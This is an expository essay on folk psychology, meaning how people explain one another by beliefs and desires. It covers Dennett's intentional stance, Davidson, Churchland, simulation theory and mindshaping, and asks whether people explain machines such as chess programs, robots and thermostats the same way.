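# Folk psychology: how people explain each other by their minds, and whether they explain machines the same way

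## Explaining behavior by beliefs and desires: the basic ideas

Folk psychology is the everyday understanding of people in terms of beliefs, desires, intentions and feelings. People use it to explain why somebody did something. Suppose a woman leaves her house, stops at the corner and walks back. A neighbor might say that she wants her keys and thinks she left them on the kitchen table. This is a mental explanation, which cites what the agent (whoever or whatever acts) believes, wants, intends or feels. A mechanistic explanation cites parts, programs, training or physical causes. For the woman, it would describe nerve cells firing and muscles contracting, and hardly anyone would offer it.

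The belief and the desire explain the walk only together. If she wants her keys but believes they are in her coat, she will search the coat and stay where she is. If she believes they are on the table but does not want them, because her son is at home to let her in, she will walk on. The belief does not have to be true. She will go to the table even if the keys are in the car. In *Folk Psychology Is Here to Stay*, Horgan and Woodward (1985) state the general principle that if someone desires a thing, has no overriding desire, and believes that a certain kind of action will bring the thing about, then normally the person will act in that way. The condition about other desires is needed because a woman who wants her keys may still leave them where they are if she has a train to catch.

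Inferring a person's beliefs and desires from an act is harder than predicting the act from them, because many combinations of belief and desire could explain the same act. In *Intentional Systems*, the philosopher Dennett (1971) gave the example of a man standing under a tree. His standing there suggests that he believes it is raining only if we assume he wants to stay dry. Any evidence that he wants to stay dry, in turn, depends on assumptions about what he believes. Observers therefore assign and revise beliefs and desires together.

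A well-known test with puppets shows that people can keep track of a belief separately from the facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997) describes the original version, by the psychologists Wimmer and Perner. A puppet called Maxi puts his chocolate in a cupboard and goes out to play. While he is away, his mother moves it to the refrigerator. When Maxi comes back for it, the experimenter asks the children where he will look. Children up to about four typically say the refrigerator, where the chocolate is, while children over five typically say the cupboard, where Maxi believes it is. The usual interpretation is that the younger children do not yet understand that a belief can be wrong, although some researchers think they have the concept but have trouble with the task.

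People explaining an action must also choose which belief to mention. The woman at the corner has many beliefs, including that she owns a table, that she is outdoors, and that keys open locks. Ying, Hillel and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Attribution as Mental Explanation*, studied how people choose. They showed 41 people animations of a player who searches boxes for keys to reach a treasure, and asked them to rank three statements about the player's beliefs by how natural each would be to say. A computer model scored the same statements in several ways. Accuracy was the probability that the statement was true, given what the player had done. Informativity was how much the statement would add for a listener who could see the scene but had drawn no conclusions from the player's moves. Causal relevance combined whether the player would have acted otherwise without the belief and whether the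 belief was enough to produce the action.

Causal relevance alone correlated with people's rankings at 0.81, compared with 0.36 for accuracy, 0.43 for informativity, and 0.68 for those two combined. When the player walks to box 1, it seems better to say "the player thinks there is a blue key in box 1" than "the player believes box 2 is empty", even if the second statement is almost certainly true. The researchers fitted the model's weights to the same rankings they used to score it, which inflates the correlation for every version of the model, but the gap is wide. Participants could choose only among beliefs, so the result bears on which belief people cite, but not on how often they would cite beliefs unprompted.

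### Folk psychology, mindreading and two senses of "intentional"

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three meanings of "folk psychology": a set of abilities, a theory of behavior stored in the brain that might underlie those abilities, and the collection of platitudes about the mind that ordinary people accept. It calls the abilities "mindreading", which is the capacity to attribute mental states to others, to predict what they will do, and to explain what they have done by those states. Psychologists more often use "theory of mind" for both the abilities and the supposed theory. Philosophers dispute whether people mindread by applying a theory, by imagining themselves in the other's place, or in some other way, but the everyday understanding can be studied without settling this dispute.

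Folk psychology covers more than beliefs and desires. Thellman and Ziemke (2019), in *The Intentional Stance Toward Robots*, also include pains, moods, character traits, rules of thumb such as "tired people are irritable", and the common view that robots have no minds.

We can also predict what people will do without considering their beliefs and desires. Suppose John expects Betty to stop at a red light. He may have reasoned that she wants to be safe and believes that stopping is safest. He may instead have relied on the generalization that most drivers stop at red lights. The philosopher Daniel Hutto suspects that he did the latter, and that philosophers and psychologists have exaggerated how often people engage in full mindreading. The woman at the corner is harder to explain this way, because people who reach a corner don't generally turn back. A neighbor who wants to make sense of her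 behavior needs some idea of what is on her mind.

The word "intentional" has two meanings that are easily confused. In ordinary English, an intentional act is one done on purpose. In philosophy, "intentional" describes anything that is about something. In *Intentionality*, Dennett and Haugeland (1987) give the example that a belief can be about icebergs, but an iceberg is not about anything. An intentional state is one that is about something, such as the belief that it is raining, the hope of a letter or the fear of a dog. An intention to go home is about going home, so intentions are intentional states too, but they are one kind among many. Thellman and Ziemke cite the philosopher John Searle's remark that German has two quite different words, *Intentionalität* and *Absicht*, whose English translations are confusingly alike.

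The woman's belief about her keys is an intentional state because it is about something, even though she did not form it on purpose. Anxiety about nothing in particular is a mental state but not an intentional one. Her shopping list is also about something, but many philosophers hold that a list gets its meaning only from the people who write and read it.

### Dennett's three stances

In 1971 Dennett asked how a person playing chess against a computer might predict its next move. He described three strategies, which he called stances.

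Someone who takes the physical stance predicts what a thing will do from its physical state and the laws of nature. For the chess computer, this would mean tracing the incoming electrical energy through every component until the machine prints its reply. Dennett thought this would work in principle, but that nobody could do it because there are far too many variables. People do take the physical stance towards computers when something has gone wrong in an obvious way, as when they predict that a machine won't answer because it isn't plugged in.

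From the design stance, one predicts what a thing will do by assuming that it will work as designed. Someone who knows the computer's program can work out its move by following the instructions step by step, without knowing how the computer is wired. The design can be described in fine detail, as transistors and switches, or more coarsely, as larger units that generate strategies and test their consequences. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) gives a more everyday example, an alarm clock. Almost anyone can tell by looking at the clock when it will ring, without knowing whether a spring or a battery drives it. If the clock were pumped full of liquid helium, its design would no longer help predict what it would do, and one would have to use the physical stance.

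Someone who takes the intentional stance predicts what a thing will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. "Intentional" here means being about something, as beliefs and desires are. Dennett's *True Believers* describes the steps. The person works out what beliefs the thing ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose, and then what desires it ought to have. The person then predicts that it will act to further its goals in light of its beliefs. Someone playing chess against a computer assumes that it has information about where the pieces stand and aims at checkmate within the rules, works out its best move, and expects that move. In Dennett's example, the computer will not take your knight because it knows that it would then lose its rook and does not want to lose it.

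By 1971, Dennett wrote, the best chess computers had become too complex for even their own designers to view from the design stance. The obstacle is practical. The designers wrote the program and could in principle follow its instructions to find the move, but no one can work through so long a computation by hand during a game. They can instead assume that the program plays well and look for the good move, as any other opponent would. When they work on an improved version, they take up the design stance again, and someone repairing the hardware takes the physical stance. Dennett saw no inconsistency in switching. Which stance suits a person depends on the task as well as on how much that person knows, so knowing how a machine was made does not by itself rule out treating it as a player.

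The intentional stance is convenient, but its predictions can fail in more ways than those of the design stance. A prediction from either stance fails if the machine breaks down. One from the intentional stance also fails if the machine works perfectly but was badly designed, because it assumes that the design is good. It can also fail if the machine's opponent is wrong about what information the machine has, if several moves are equally good, or if the opponent is too weak a player to find the best move. Every human is now too weak in this way when playing a top chess program. A player can still be confident that such a program will not give its queen away for nothing, while having little idea which strong move it will choose.

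Dennett thought the intentional stance is our common-sense way of understanding people. We start by assuming that others are rational. When a prediction fails, we first look for something the person did not know (she must not have seen the sign) and only later doubt the person's reason. We predict animals' behavior in the same way. If a mouse can see a cat waiting at one hole and cheese at another, we know it will go toward the cheese, even if we have never read about maze experiments.

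Zerilli et al. (2019), discussing how automated decisions should be explained, give the example of Mary, who stays in on Saturday night because she spent too much the week before and is saving to buy a home. This is a good explanation, and it consists entirely of beliefs and desires. An account of her decision in terms of billions of neurons would be no use to her friends, and Mary would not think of giving it.

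In 1971, Dennett said that the predictions are the same whether one speaks of the chess computer's beliefs and desires or of its stored information and goal specifications, so he did not have to hold that it really has beliefs. Ten years later, in *True Believers*, he made a stronger claim: anything whose behavior the intentional stance predicts reliably and extensively is a believer in the fullest sense. This is a claim about what belief is, and a person can reject it and still use the intentional stance.

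### Three questions about machines

People say that a chess program is thinking about its next move. This raises three independent questions: whether people often use mental words for machines, whether they believe the machine has a mind, and whether it is right to explain the machine in those words.

People can describe something in mental terms without believing that it really has a mind. Thellman, Silvervarg and Ziemke (2017), in *Folk-Psychological Interpretation of Human vs. Humanoid Robot Behavior*, give the example of someone watching Donald Duck chase two chipmunks who are after his pancakes. The viewer understands that Donald is angry but does not believe that he exists. Similarly, according to Thellman and Ziemke, a person may describe a robot's behavior in mental terms and then, when asked directly, deny that it has a mind.

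Thellman and Ziemke separate the question of whether robots in fact have minds from the question of whether attributing a robot's behavior to mental states helps people predict it. One can say that a thermostat wants the room at 73 degrees and knows that the temperature has fallen, but this predicts nothing that a description of the device would not. Thellman and Ziemke wrote in 2019 that researchers had hardly begun to measure how useful it is to describe robots this way.

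On Datteri's (2025) analysis, attributing a belief to a robot already involves taking a view about whether the belief is real. Researchers commonly say that people "attribute" mental states to robots without committing themselves to the reality of those states, but Datteri thinks this separates words from beliefs too quickly. For John to have attributed to a robot the belief that some object is a toy horse, he must have done more than say certain words or tick a box on a questionnaire. If this is right, "attribution" can mean either a remark or a conviction, and a study that records only what people say about robots has not yet measured what they believe.

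Besides people who believe or deny that a robot has a mind, Datteri allows for people who have no opinion, people who treat the robot's mind as part of a story, and people who use mental words for something in the machine that is not mental. Someone may also use mental terms only to predict the robot's behavior, much as one accepts a premise for the sake of argument. Thellman and Ziemke knew of no evidence that people's beliefs about a robot's mind change how they predict its behavior. Datteri replies that the lack of evidence is a good reason to check whether they do.

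Someone who describes a thing in mental terms has not necessarily taken Dennett's intentional stance toward it. Taking that stance means assuming the thing is rational, and *The Attribution of Rationality to Robots* points out that people may credit a robot with mental states while expecting it to behave irrationally.

The claim to be tested is that people routinely explain each other by their minds, and do so less for things that people have built. Dennett thought the first part was obvious, since people use the strategy "all the time", and so effortlessly that they overlook it. Hutto's doubts about Betty and the red light are a reason to count how often people do this instead of assuming it. The second part is somewhat plausible, because somebody knows a machine's design, so a mechanistic explanation is available in a way that it isn't for a friend. The chess computer is evidence against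 it, because even its designers had to treat it as a player. Veit and Browning (2023), in *Social robots and the intentional stance*, describe people who regard social robots as mere designed artifacts but are willing to interact with them as if they were real agents.

The claim is about a difference in degree, so testing it requires comparing how often people give a mental explanation for the same behavior in a person and in a machine. Finding people who say that a robot "wants" something would not refute it.

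## Philosophical accounts of how mental explanation works between people

### Are reasons causes?

When the neighbor says that the woman turned back because she wanted her keys, the meaning of "because" is not obvious. In "the window broke because a rock hit it", the word introduces a cause. Many philosophers of the 1950s and early 1960s thought that it does not do so when it introduces a person's reason.

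Elizabeth Anscombe, in *Intention* (1957), held that an action is intentional when the question "Why?" applies to it in the sense that asks for the agent's reason. Somebody pacing up and down may answer that the martial music is exciting. Anscombe called this a mental cause and distinguished it from an answer such as "to fetch my keys", which gives the person's purpose. A. I. Melden, in *Free Action* (1961), argued that the intention behind an action cannot be its cause, using the example of a driver who raises an arm to signal a turn. Melden said that a cause must be logically distinct from its effect, as a rock is distinct from the breaking of a window. The driver's intention fails this test because nobody can say what it is an intention to do without mentioning the action. On Melden's view, we understand the movement by seeing that it was a signal, and causes are irrelevant to that.

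Donald Davidson defended the older, common-sense view that people's reasons cause their actions in *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963). He defined a person's "primary reason" for an action as a favorable attitude toward actions of some kind, together with a belief that this action is of that kind. The attitude may be a desire, a sense of duty or a passing whim. A reason explains an action only under some descriptions. For example, a man flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler. Davidson counted this as one action with four descriptions. The man's wish for light explains why he flipped the switch, but it isn't a reason for alerting the prowler.

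Davidson's main argument is about people who have more reasons than they act on. Suppose the woman at the corner wants her keys and also sees a tiresome acquaintance coming toward her. Either gives her a reason to turn back, but she may have done so only for the keys and would have put up with the acquaintance. So a person can have a reason for an action and perform it, but not for that reason. Davidson thought the difference must be that one reason caused the action and the other did not. Melden's account of signaling cannot explain this difference, because a driver who knows he ought to signal and raises his arm may have raised it for some other reason. People can even be wrong about their own reasons. Someone who poisons Charles may want both to spare him pain and to be rid of him, and may be mistaken about which desire led to the poisoning.

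Davidson replied to Melden's point about logical distinctness that how we describe two events does not settle whether one caused the other. If A caused B, we can call A "the cause of B". The sentence "the cause of B caused B" is then true by logic alone, but A still caused B. Another objection was that causes imply general laws, whereas a man who gives way to a threat today may not give way tomorrow. Davidson answered that we can be certain a rock broke a window without knowing any law that predicts which blows break which windows. Some law must cover the case, but it may describe the events in quite different terms. For example, a hurricane reported on page 5 of Tuesday's newspaper may cause a catastrophe reported on page 13 of Wednesday's, but nobody looks for a law connecting pages 5 and 13. The laws behind human action may be neurological or physical, in which case the neighbor's explanation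 and a neuroscientist's can both be true of the same walk.

According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, Davidson was mainly responsible for demolishing the earlier consensus, and philosophers now often regard the causal view as obvious. It still has a gap, the problem of deviant causal chains, which Speaks (2004) lists in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*. In Davidson's own later example, a climber wants to be rid of the weight of another man on the rope and believes that letting go would do it. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His desire and belief caused the fall, but he did not drop the man on purpose. Davidson had said from the start that his two conditions were not sufficient, and there is still no agreed way to complete them. *Reasons for Action* (2011) objects on different grounds that his answer leaves it hard to see what place the agent's own reasons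 have in explaining the action.

A chess program's move may protect its queen, but by Davidson's argument, the goal of protecting the queen explains the move only if a state of the program with that content helped produce it. Anscombe would ask whether her question "Why?" applies to the program at all.

### Folk psychology as a theory

Even if reasons are causes, we do not see them. In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars imagined how people might have come to talk about them. In his story, our ancestors could describe only public things, including what people did and said. They could say what a remark meant or that it was true, but they had no words for thoughts. A genius named Jones noticed that people behave intelligently even when they are silent. He proposed that speaking aloud is the last stage of a process that begins with "inner speech".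 This inner speech makes no sound and involves no hidden tongue moving, but like ordinary speech it is about things. Jones called these inner episodes thoughts. They explained behavior roughly as molecules explain the pressure of a gas, in that nobody had observed them but there was good reason to believe in them.

Jones then taught the theory to others. Tom, watching Dick, could say what Dick was thinking. At first, Dick could tell what he himself was thinking only from the same evidence. Jones applauded when Dick's reports of his thoughts agreed with his behavior and frowned when they did not, until Dick could give fairly reliable reports without watching himself. In the story, people explain others by their thoughts before anyone can report their own thoughts directly. Sellars did not offer it as history, and he warned that it would be misleading simply to call thoughts theoretical. He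 wanted to show that thoughts can be private, in that each of us has a special way of knowing our own, even though people learn the concept of a thought together and apply it on public evidence.

Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, turned this into a method for defining mental words. He compared it to a detective's account of a murder. The detective says that X, Y and Z conspired, that Y set a bomb in the attic, that X met Z in the billiard room, and so on. Nobody knows beforehand who X, Y and Z are, but the story gives each of them a role. If it turns out to be true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard and of no other three people, then X is Plum, Y is Peacock and Z is Mustard. For the mind, the story consists of the platitudes about mental states that everyone knows and knows that everyone else knows. Three simple ones might be:

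1. Going without water for a long time tends to cause thirst.
2. Light from a glass of water reaching a person's open eyes tends to cause the belief that there is water within reach.
3. Thirst and the belief that there is water within reach together tend to cause drinking.

The next step is to replace the mental words with variables. Going without water tends to cause *x*, light from the glass tends to cause *y*, and *x* and *y* together tend to cause drinking. Together these claims form T(*x*, *y*), whose only words are for stimuli, behavior and causing. The claim that some pair of states fits it is ∃*x*∃*y* T(*x*, *y*), which logicians call the theory's Ramsey sentence. Lewis thought that anyone who puts forward such a theory also implies that only one pair fits. Thirst is then the first member of that pair and the belief is the second. If physiologists discover that the neural states N₁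 and N₂ are the pair that fits, then thirst is N₁ and the belief is N₂. This identification follows from what the words mean and what the physiologists found, so they do not have to adopt it for the sake of simplicity.

Although thirst and the belief each appear in the other's role, the definition is not circular, because it removes all the mental words at once. It also does not reduce thirst to a habit of drinking, since thirst leads to drinking only together with the belief. Lewis allowed for errors in common sense by requiring only most of the platitudes to be true, which in this example would mean any two of the three. If nothing came close to fitting, none of the mental words would name anything. He admitted that he had not tested whether mental words really get their meaning this way. The one piece of evidence he offered was that the platitudes feel true by definition.

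Lewis noted that different neural "(or other)" states might fill these roles in different organisms. A machine could therefore have beliefs if its states filled the roles, whatever it was made of. If only three platitudes defined the roles, they would be too easy to fill. A robot that refills its own tank when it gets a low-water signal and its camera detects water comes close to satisfying all three, at least if refilling counts as drinking. The full set of platitudes also covers regret, hope, toothache and changing one's mind, and a machine that satisfied most of it would have to be much more like a person.

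Lewis was concerned with what mental words mean. Many philosophers and psychologists go further and claim that people have a theory of behavior stored in their brains and reason from it when they explain one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says the theory is often compared to grammar, which speakers use without being able to state it. Alison Gopnik, a developmental psychologist, holds that children arrive at the theory as scientists do, by first ignoring awkward observations, then patching the old theory, and finally replacing it. Critics object that children working separately should then reach different theories at different ages, whereas most seem to reach the same one on about the same schedule. They take this as a sign that much of the theory is innate, although other researchers report considerable variation between cultures.

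Jerry Fodor argued that we should believe the theory because it works. In *Psychosemantics* (1987) he imagined a stranger phoning from Arizona to invite him to lecture there the following Tuesday. Fodor accepts and names a flight, and several days later the stranger is there to meet his plane. Each has predicted from a few words where the other's body would be, by assuming that people mean what they say and do what they intend. Physics is our best science of moving bodies, but nobody could use it to make this prediction in practice. Fodor thought we overlook this success because the predictions so rarely fail.

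Jones, Mulaire and Stich (1991), in *Staving Off Catastrophe*, quote Fodor's warning that the collapse of common-sense psychology would be "the greatest intellectual catastrophe in the history of our species". They report that he thought defending it required a possible science that posits states which can be true or false (or satisfied or unsatisfied), have causal powers, and mostly fit common-sense generalizations.

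These conditions are harder to meet than the airport story suggests. Hilary Putnam had imagined a Twin Earth where the rivers are filled with a different compound, XYZ, that looks just like water. An Earthling and an exact physical double on Twin Earth both say "water is wet". One is talking about H₂O and the other about XYZ, so their beliefs differ although their brains are identical. But a science that classifies states by their causal powers should apparently treat identical brains alike, so it cannot classify beliefs the way common sense does. Fodor accepted this and proposed that science use "narrow content", which the two speakers share. Narrow content is a function that gives a thought about H₂O if the thinker lives on Earth and one about XYZ if the thinker lives on Twin Earth. Jones and colleagues suspect that narrow content does not meet Fodor's own conditions, because a thought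 is true or false only once it is settled where the thinker lives.

If folk psychology is a theory, whether it applies to something doesn't depend on how closely that thing resembles the person using it. By Fodor's argument, people have a reason to use it for a machine to the extent that it predicts what the machine will do. His conditions would then require the machine to have internal states that have the right contents and cause its behavior.

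### Churchland's case that the theory is false

If folk psychology is a theory, it can be wrong. Eliminative materialism is the view that common sense is badly mistaken about the mind, and that at least some of the states people ordinarily attribute to one another do not exist (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Eliminative Materialism*). Churchland (1981) makes the best-known case for it in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*. Propositional attitudes are states such as believing that it is raining or hoping that it will stop.

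Churchland argued that folk psychology has the form of a scientific theory. In physics, a body of mass *m* under a net force *f* accelerates at *f*/*m*. In folk psychology, someone who hopes that *p* and discovers that *p* is pleased that *p*. The physical law uses numbers to relate quantities and the psychological law uses propositions to relate attitudes, but Churchland saw no other difference between them. He also thought this explained how we know that other people have minds. On his view, we accept that they do because the hypothesis explains their behavior better than its rivals, so we need not reason from our own case. A Martian with a very different psychology could attribute beliefs and desires to us correctly in the same way.

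Churchland granted that folk psychology explains and predicts behavior with a good deal of success, but he thought its overall record was poor. It explains almost nothing about sleep, mental illness, memory, perceptual illusions or how anyone catches a ball on the run. It cannot explain how infants and animals learn, because it treats learning as handling propositions, which is itself a skill that has to be learned. It has hardly improved in more than two thousand years, and we explain people with it scarcely better than Sophocles did. Its range has also shrunk, since people once literally explained the wind by its anger and the moon by its jealousy. And while chemistry, evolutionary biology and neuroscience fit together, beliefs and desires have no clear place among them. Churchland compared folk psychology to alchemy while chemistry was taking shape, but he concluded only that the theory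 is a serious candidate for elimination.

Some critics say the claim that there are no beliefs refutes itself. Asserting it expresses a belief, so if the claim were true, asserting it would be meaningless. Churchland answered with a parallel from the seventeenth century. Someone denies that vital spirit exists, and an opponent replies that a speaker without vital spirit would be dead and could not be saying anything. The opponent is assuming the theory in dispute. Similarly, critics who make the charge of self-refutation assume that words have meaning only because they express beliefs.

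Horgan and Woodward replied that there is no reason to expect the same theory to explain actions, sleep and illusions. They also argued that folk psychology has changed, since people now refer more readily to unconscious motives and the pressure of circumstances than they did two centuries ago. Their first point seems right, at least in that nobody faults chemistry for failing to explain inflation. But it does not answer the complaint that folk psychology is isolated from the other sciences, which is probably the strongest of Churchland's three. The usual answer is the functionalist one, that beliefs are defined by their roles, as in Lewis, and that we should not expect those roles to match anything in particular in neuroscience. Churchland objected that an alchemist could have defended the four spirits of matter in the same way, by calling "ensouled by mercury" a functional state that makes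 things shine and melt.

Other critics deny that folk psychology is the kind of thing that could be false. Van der Burg and Eardley (2000), in *Does the Man on the Clapham Omnibus have a Labcoat in his Closet?*, accept that Churchland's argument is valid but reject its premise that folk psychology is an empirical theory. They add that he relies on neuroscience that does not yet exist. Gall (2014), in *Commonsense Psychology*, also treats the everyday understanding of action as a practice of explaining, and thinks it is a mistake to regard attitudes as inner states that cause behavior. Stich and Ravenscroft, in *What is folk psychology?*, point out that whether folk psychology could be false depends on which sense of the term is meant. It can refer to a theory in people's heads, which may turn out not to exist, leaving Churchland nothing to call false. It can also refer to the platitudes people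 accept, which may be false however the brain works.

If Churchland is right, describing a machine in terms of beliefs would be no worse a mistake than describing a person that way, and habit would explain why people do one more readily than the other. He expected real artificial intelligence eventually, but suspected that assembling a convincing set of outward behaviors was the wrong way to achieve it, just as imitating gold's outward properties had been the wrong way to make gold.

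### Simulation

Simulation theorists think people need much less knowledge about minds than the theory accounts imply, because they can use their own minds to work out what others will do. To predict whether the woman will go back, the neighbor imagines being at the corner without keys and notices what he would do. Robert Gordon and Jane Heal each proposed a view of this kind in 1986, and Alvin Goldman followed in 1989.

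Gordon observed that chess players report looking at the board from the other side and treating the opponent's pieces as their own. A threat to the white queen, which had been a reason to make a move, becomes a reason not to make it. Gordon thought the player reasons about the board as the opponent and predicts whatever move then seems right, without first reaching a conclusion about himself and transferring it to the opponent. Goldman thought the person does recognize what mental state the imagined situation has produced in himself and then attributes that state to the other person, while trying to keep his own beliefs and wishes from affecting the result.

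Heal argues that nobody can write down a theory that would predict a person's conclusions. Almost anything a person knows may be relevant to what she decides, so the theory would have to include an account of which facts bear on which questions. The neighbor does not need such a theory, because he can think about keys, doors and locks himself and will usually reach the same conclusions as the person he is predicting. This works only for thinking that follows reasons. It would not predict the effects of alcohol, for example, because imagining that one has drunk six glasses of wine does not make one slur one's words.

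Goldman used an example from the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky. Two men share a car to the airport, get stuck in traffic and arrive half an hour after both their flights were due to leave. One man's flight left on time, but the other's was delayed and left five minutes ago. When people were asked who is more upset, 96 percent chose the man who missed his flight by five minutes. Goldman doubted that these people had ever learned a law about near misses. It seems more likely that they imagined both disappointments and found one worse.

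Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols replied that if people used their own minds as models, their predictions should reproduce the quirks of those minds, even quirks nobody has told them about, but often they do not. The psychologist Ellen Langer found that people who had picked their own lottery ticket wanted far more money to sell it than people who had simply been given one, and most of us would not have guessed this. We seem to be consulting a theory with a gap in it. Simulationists answer that people may imagine the situation badly, and that a good model gives wrong results from wrong inputs. This answer is fair, but it makes their view hard to test unless one can say in advance which situations people imagine badly. Many philosophers, including Goldman, now favor some mixture of theory and simulation.

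Simulating others works only to the extent that they are like us. Churchland's hypothetical Martian could explain us by theory but not by simulation. Gordon noted that chess players imagine the game from the other side even against a computer, which is reasonable because the program is also designed to pursue checkmate under the same rules. Doing so would not help them foresee a fault in the program or a move that depends on searching millions of positions.

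### Real patterns

Dennett wants to keep beliefs without requiring, as Fodor does, that each be a distinct state in the head. In *Real Patterns* (1991), he considers a picture made of many black and white dots. One can always transmit it by listing every dot, but if the dots form stripes, a much shorter description will do, even if it has to list some misplaced dots as exceptions. Dennett proposes that a pattern is real if such a shorter description exists, whether or not anybody has noticed it. On his view, beliefs and desires are a description of this kind for behavior. It leaves out nearly everything about the body, but despite some errors, we can use it to predict a great deal about what will happen next.

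In *True Believers*, Dennett imagines Martians who could predict every human movement from physics. They could foresee exactly how a stockbroker's fingers would move in placing an order for shares. But unless they saw the broker as wanting to buy, they would miss a real pattern, which is that many other movements and sounds would have placed the same order. One finds this pattern by taking the intentional stance, which involves assuming that the broker is more or less rational.

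Because of this assumption, some philosophers regard folk psychology as an ideal that people approximate, and so as something neuroscience could not refute. Churchland, who took Dennett to hold such a view, thought it had little merit. He argued that the laws of folk psychology rely on logical relations between propositions, but this doesn't make them ideals, just as relying on arithmetic doesn't make the gas laws ideals. We happen to approve of most of the patterns folk psychology describes, but not all of them, such as the pattern that someone who longs for a thing with all her heart will be shattered to learn she cannot have it. He also thought the rationality that folk psychology describes is rather thin and falls well short of what any child's reasoning displays.

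A different difficulty comes from Davidson. The woman's turning back fits a desire to get her keys and a desire to avoid an acquaintance equally well. If beliefs and desires are only patterns in behavior, what makes one of these the reason she acted on? Dennett can point to a wider pattern that includes what she would have done in other circumstances, such as whether she would have walked on if the keys had been in her pocket. This will usually settle the question. When two interpretations still predict equally well, Dennett accepts that there is no further fact about which is correct. Fodor and other realists find that hard to believe because they think the answer lies in what was going on inside her.

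On Dennett's account, a machine can count as a believer without resembling a person internally. If attributing beliefs to it gives a shorter description of its behavior, people who treat it as a believer have found a real pattern in that behavior.

### Roles, norms, traits and habits

The accounts so far assume that people ordinarily explain one another by beliefs and desires. In *Do Apes Read Minds?*, Andrews (2012) thinks this mischaracterizes everyday practice. People do attribute beliefs, but more often they consider others' mood, personality, past behavior, and what somebody in that position ought to do. We expect a shopper to go to the checkout before leaving and do not ask what the shopper believes about checkouts. When Sherlock Holmes wonders what a respectable gentleman was doing at the window of an opium den, he is puzzled because the behavior does not fit the man's character.

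Andrews holds that a folk psychologist must be able to tell agents from non-agents and to build models of individuals, which may include their beliefs but also their traits, group memberships, social roles and histories. Skill at this comes in degrees, so an ape or a small child may have some of it without being able to attribute a belief. Andrews argues that even passing tests like the one with Maxi's chocolate does not require the idea of belief, because other methods could give the right prediction. She would rather study whether an animal or a child tries to find out why somebody did something unexpected.

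Shaun Gallagher goes further, holding that in face-to-face encounters we usually see what another person is doing and feeling in her gestures, gaze and expression, and respond without inferring anything hidden. We theorize or simulate only when this fails. Shannon Spaulding, in *How We Understand Others* (2018), accepts that we understand others by mindreading but thinks philosophers have idealized it. On her account, people quickly sort others by age, gender, race and occupation, expect the traits they associate with those groups, and judge members of their own group differently from outsiders. Often they are not trying to be accurate, and may instead want to get through the conversation quickly or think well of themselves.

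Defenders of mindreading reply to Gallagher that their claim is about unconscious processes, so our not noticing any inference proves little. Another reply, about traits, comes from Davidson's much earlier discussion of Gilbert Ryle. If we say that a man boasted from vanity, we do not mention his beliefs, but we imply that he wanted others to admire him and thought boasting would make them do so. A trait may thus explain an action partly by indicating what sort of reason the person had. This reply works well for vanity and greed, but less well for a driver who stops at a red light, where the rule and the habit seem to be enough to explain the action. Neither side can settle by reflection alone how common such cases are.

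If Andrews is right, mental explanation is less dominant between people than philosophers have supposed, and the contrast with machines may be correspondingly smaller. Similarly, someone who expects a ticket machine to print a ticket after taking the money is relying on what such machines generally do. They do not need to attribute beliefs to the machine or know how it works, so a person who does not explain a machine by its mind is not necessarily explaining it mechanistically.

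### Attributing reasons as a way of shaping people

All these accounts treat the person who explains as an observer. Victoria McGeer and Tadeusz Zawidzki think this leaves out much of what happens when people attribute reasons to one another. McGeer argues in *The Regulative Dimension of Folk Psychology* (2007) that learning folk psychology means learning to behave as someone with beliefs and desires should. Suppose the woman tells her neighbor that she is going back for her keys, then walks past her house. He will ask what happened, and she will have to give a reason, admit that she forgot, or change course. People who expect such questions try to act consistently with what they say they want. This makes them easier to predict, and the predictions work partly because everyone involved has helped to make them true.

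This explains Fodor's success at the airport differently. The stranger is there because he committed himself to being there and will have to apologize if he is not. In Sellars's story, Jones was already doing something similar when he applauded and frowned at Dick, although he was training Dick to report his thoughts rather than live up to them.

Zawidzki argues in *Mindshaping* (2013) that any stretch of behavior fits countless combinations of belief and desire, as in Dennett's example of the man under the tree. An observer who had to choose among them all could never do so quickly enough to cooperate with anyone. Zawidzki thinks humans solved this problem by making one another alike. Children imitate adults closely, adults teach them, and groups punish those who break their norms. Among people who grow up this way, rough methods of prediction are good enough. Attributing full beliefs and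 desires came later, and one of its main uses is to excuse or justify unexpected behavior.

One may object that shaping presupposes mindreading, because one must know what someone intended before correcting her for acting against it. Zawidzki can reply that much teaching and imitation need only a grasp of what someone is visibly trying to do, which takes far less than attributing beliefs. McGeer's view does not depend on whether shaping or mindreading came first. She can allow that people also theorize and simulate, as long as holding each other to account helps explain why they succeed. The philosophical argument makes it likely that accountability has this effect, but showing that it does would take evidence, for instance that people become more consistent after being asked for their reasons.

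Regulation of this kind needs a partner who can respond to norms. Engineers can change a machine by correcting it, and a program may even produce an apology, but on McGeer's view the machine must also recognize that it has fallen short of what it said and change its conduct for that reason. If it cannot, a person who says "you told me you would" to it is only observing it.

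## Philosophical arguments about machines whose makers know the design

People who explain each other's behavior rarely know how the other person works inside. A machine's makers know its design, which seems to leave less for beliefs and desires to explain. Philosophers have given several reasons for thinking so. Knowing the design might make a mental explanation unnecessary. It might also show that the machine's purposes belong to its makers, or that nothing in the machine corresponds to words like "belief" and "desire". Finally, a complete explanation of one kind might rule out any other kind.

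### The thermostat

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1979) used a very simple machine, a thermostat, to show what ascribing beliefs involves. The thermostat turns the heat on when the room is a degree colder than the setting, turns it off when the room is a degree warmer, and does nothing in between. McCarthy ascribed three possible beliefs to it (that the room is too cold, too hot, or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. It has no opinion about the weather or the battle of Waterloo, or even about whether the heat is on, and it has no beliefs about its own beliefs.

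McCarthy called an ascription legitimate when it gives the same information about a machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps somebody understand, predict, repair or improve the machine. By these standards, ascribing beliefs to the thermostat is legitimate but of little use, because anyone can understand the device without them. He admitted that he insisted on doing so partly to provoke people who thought it sloppy to ascribe beliefs to any machine.

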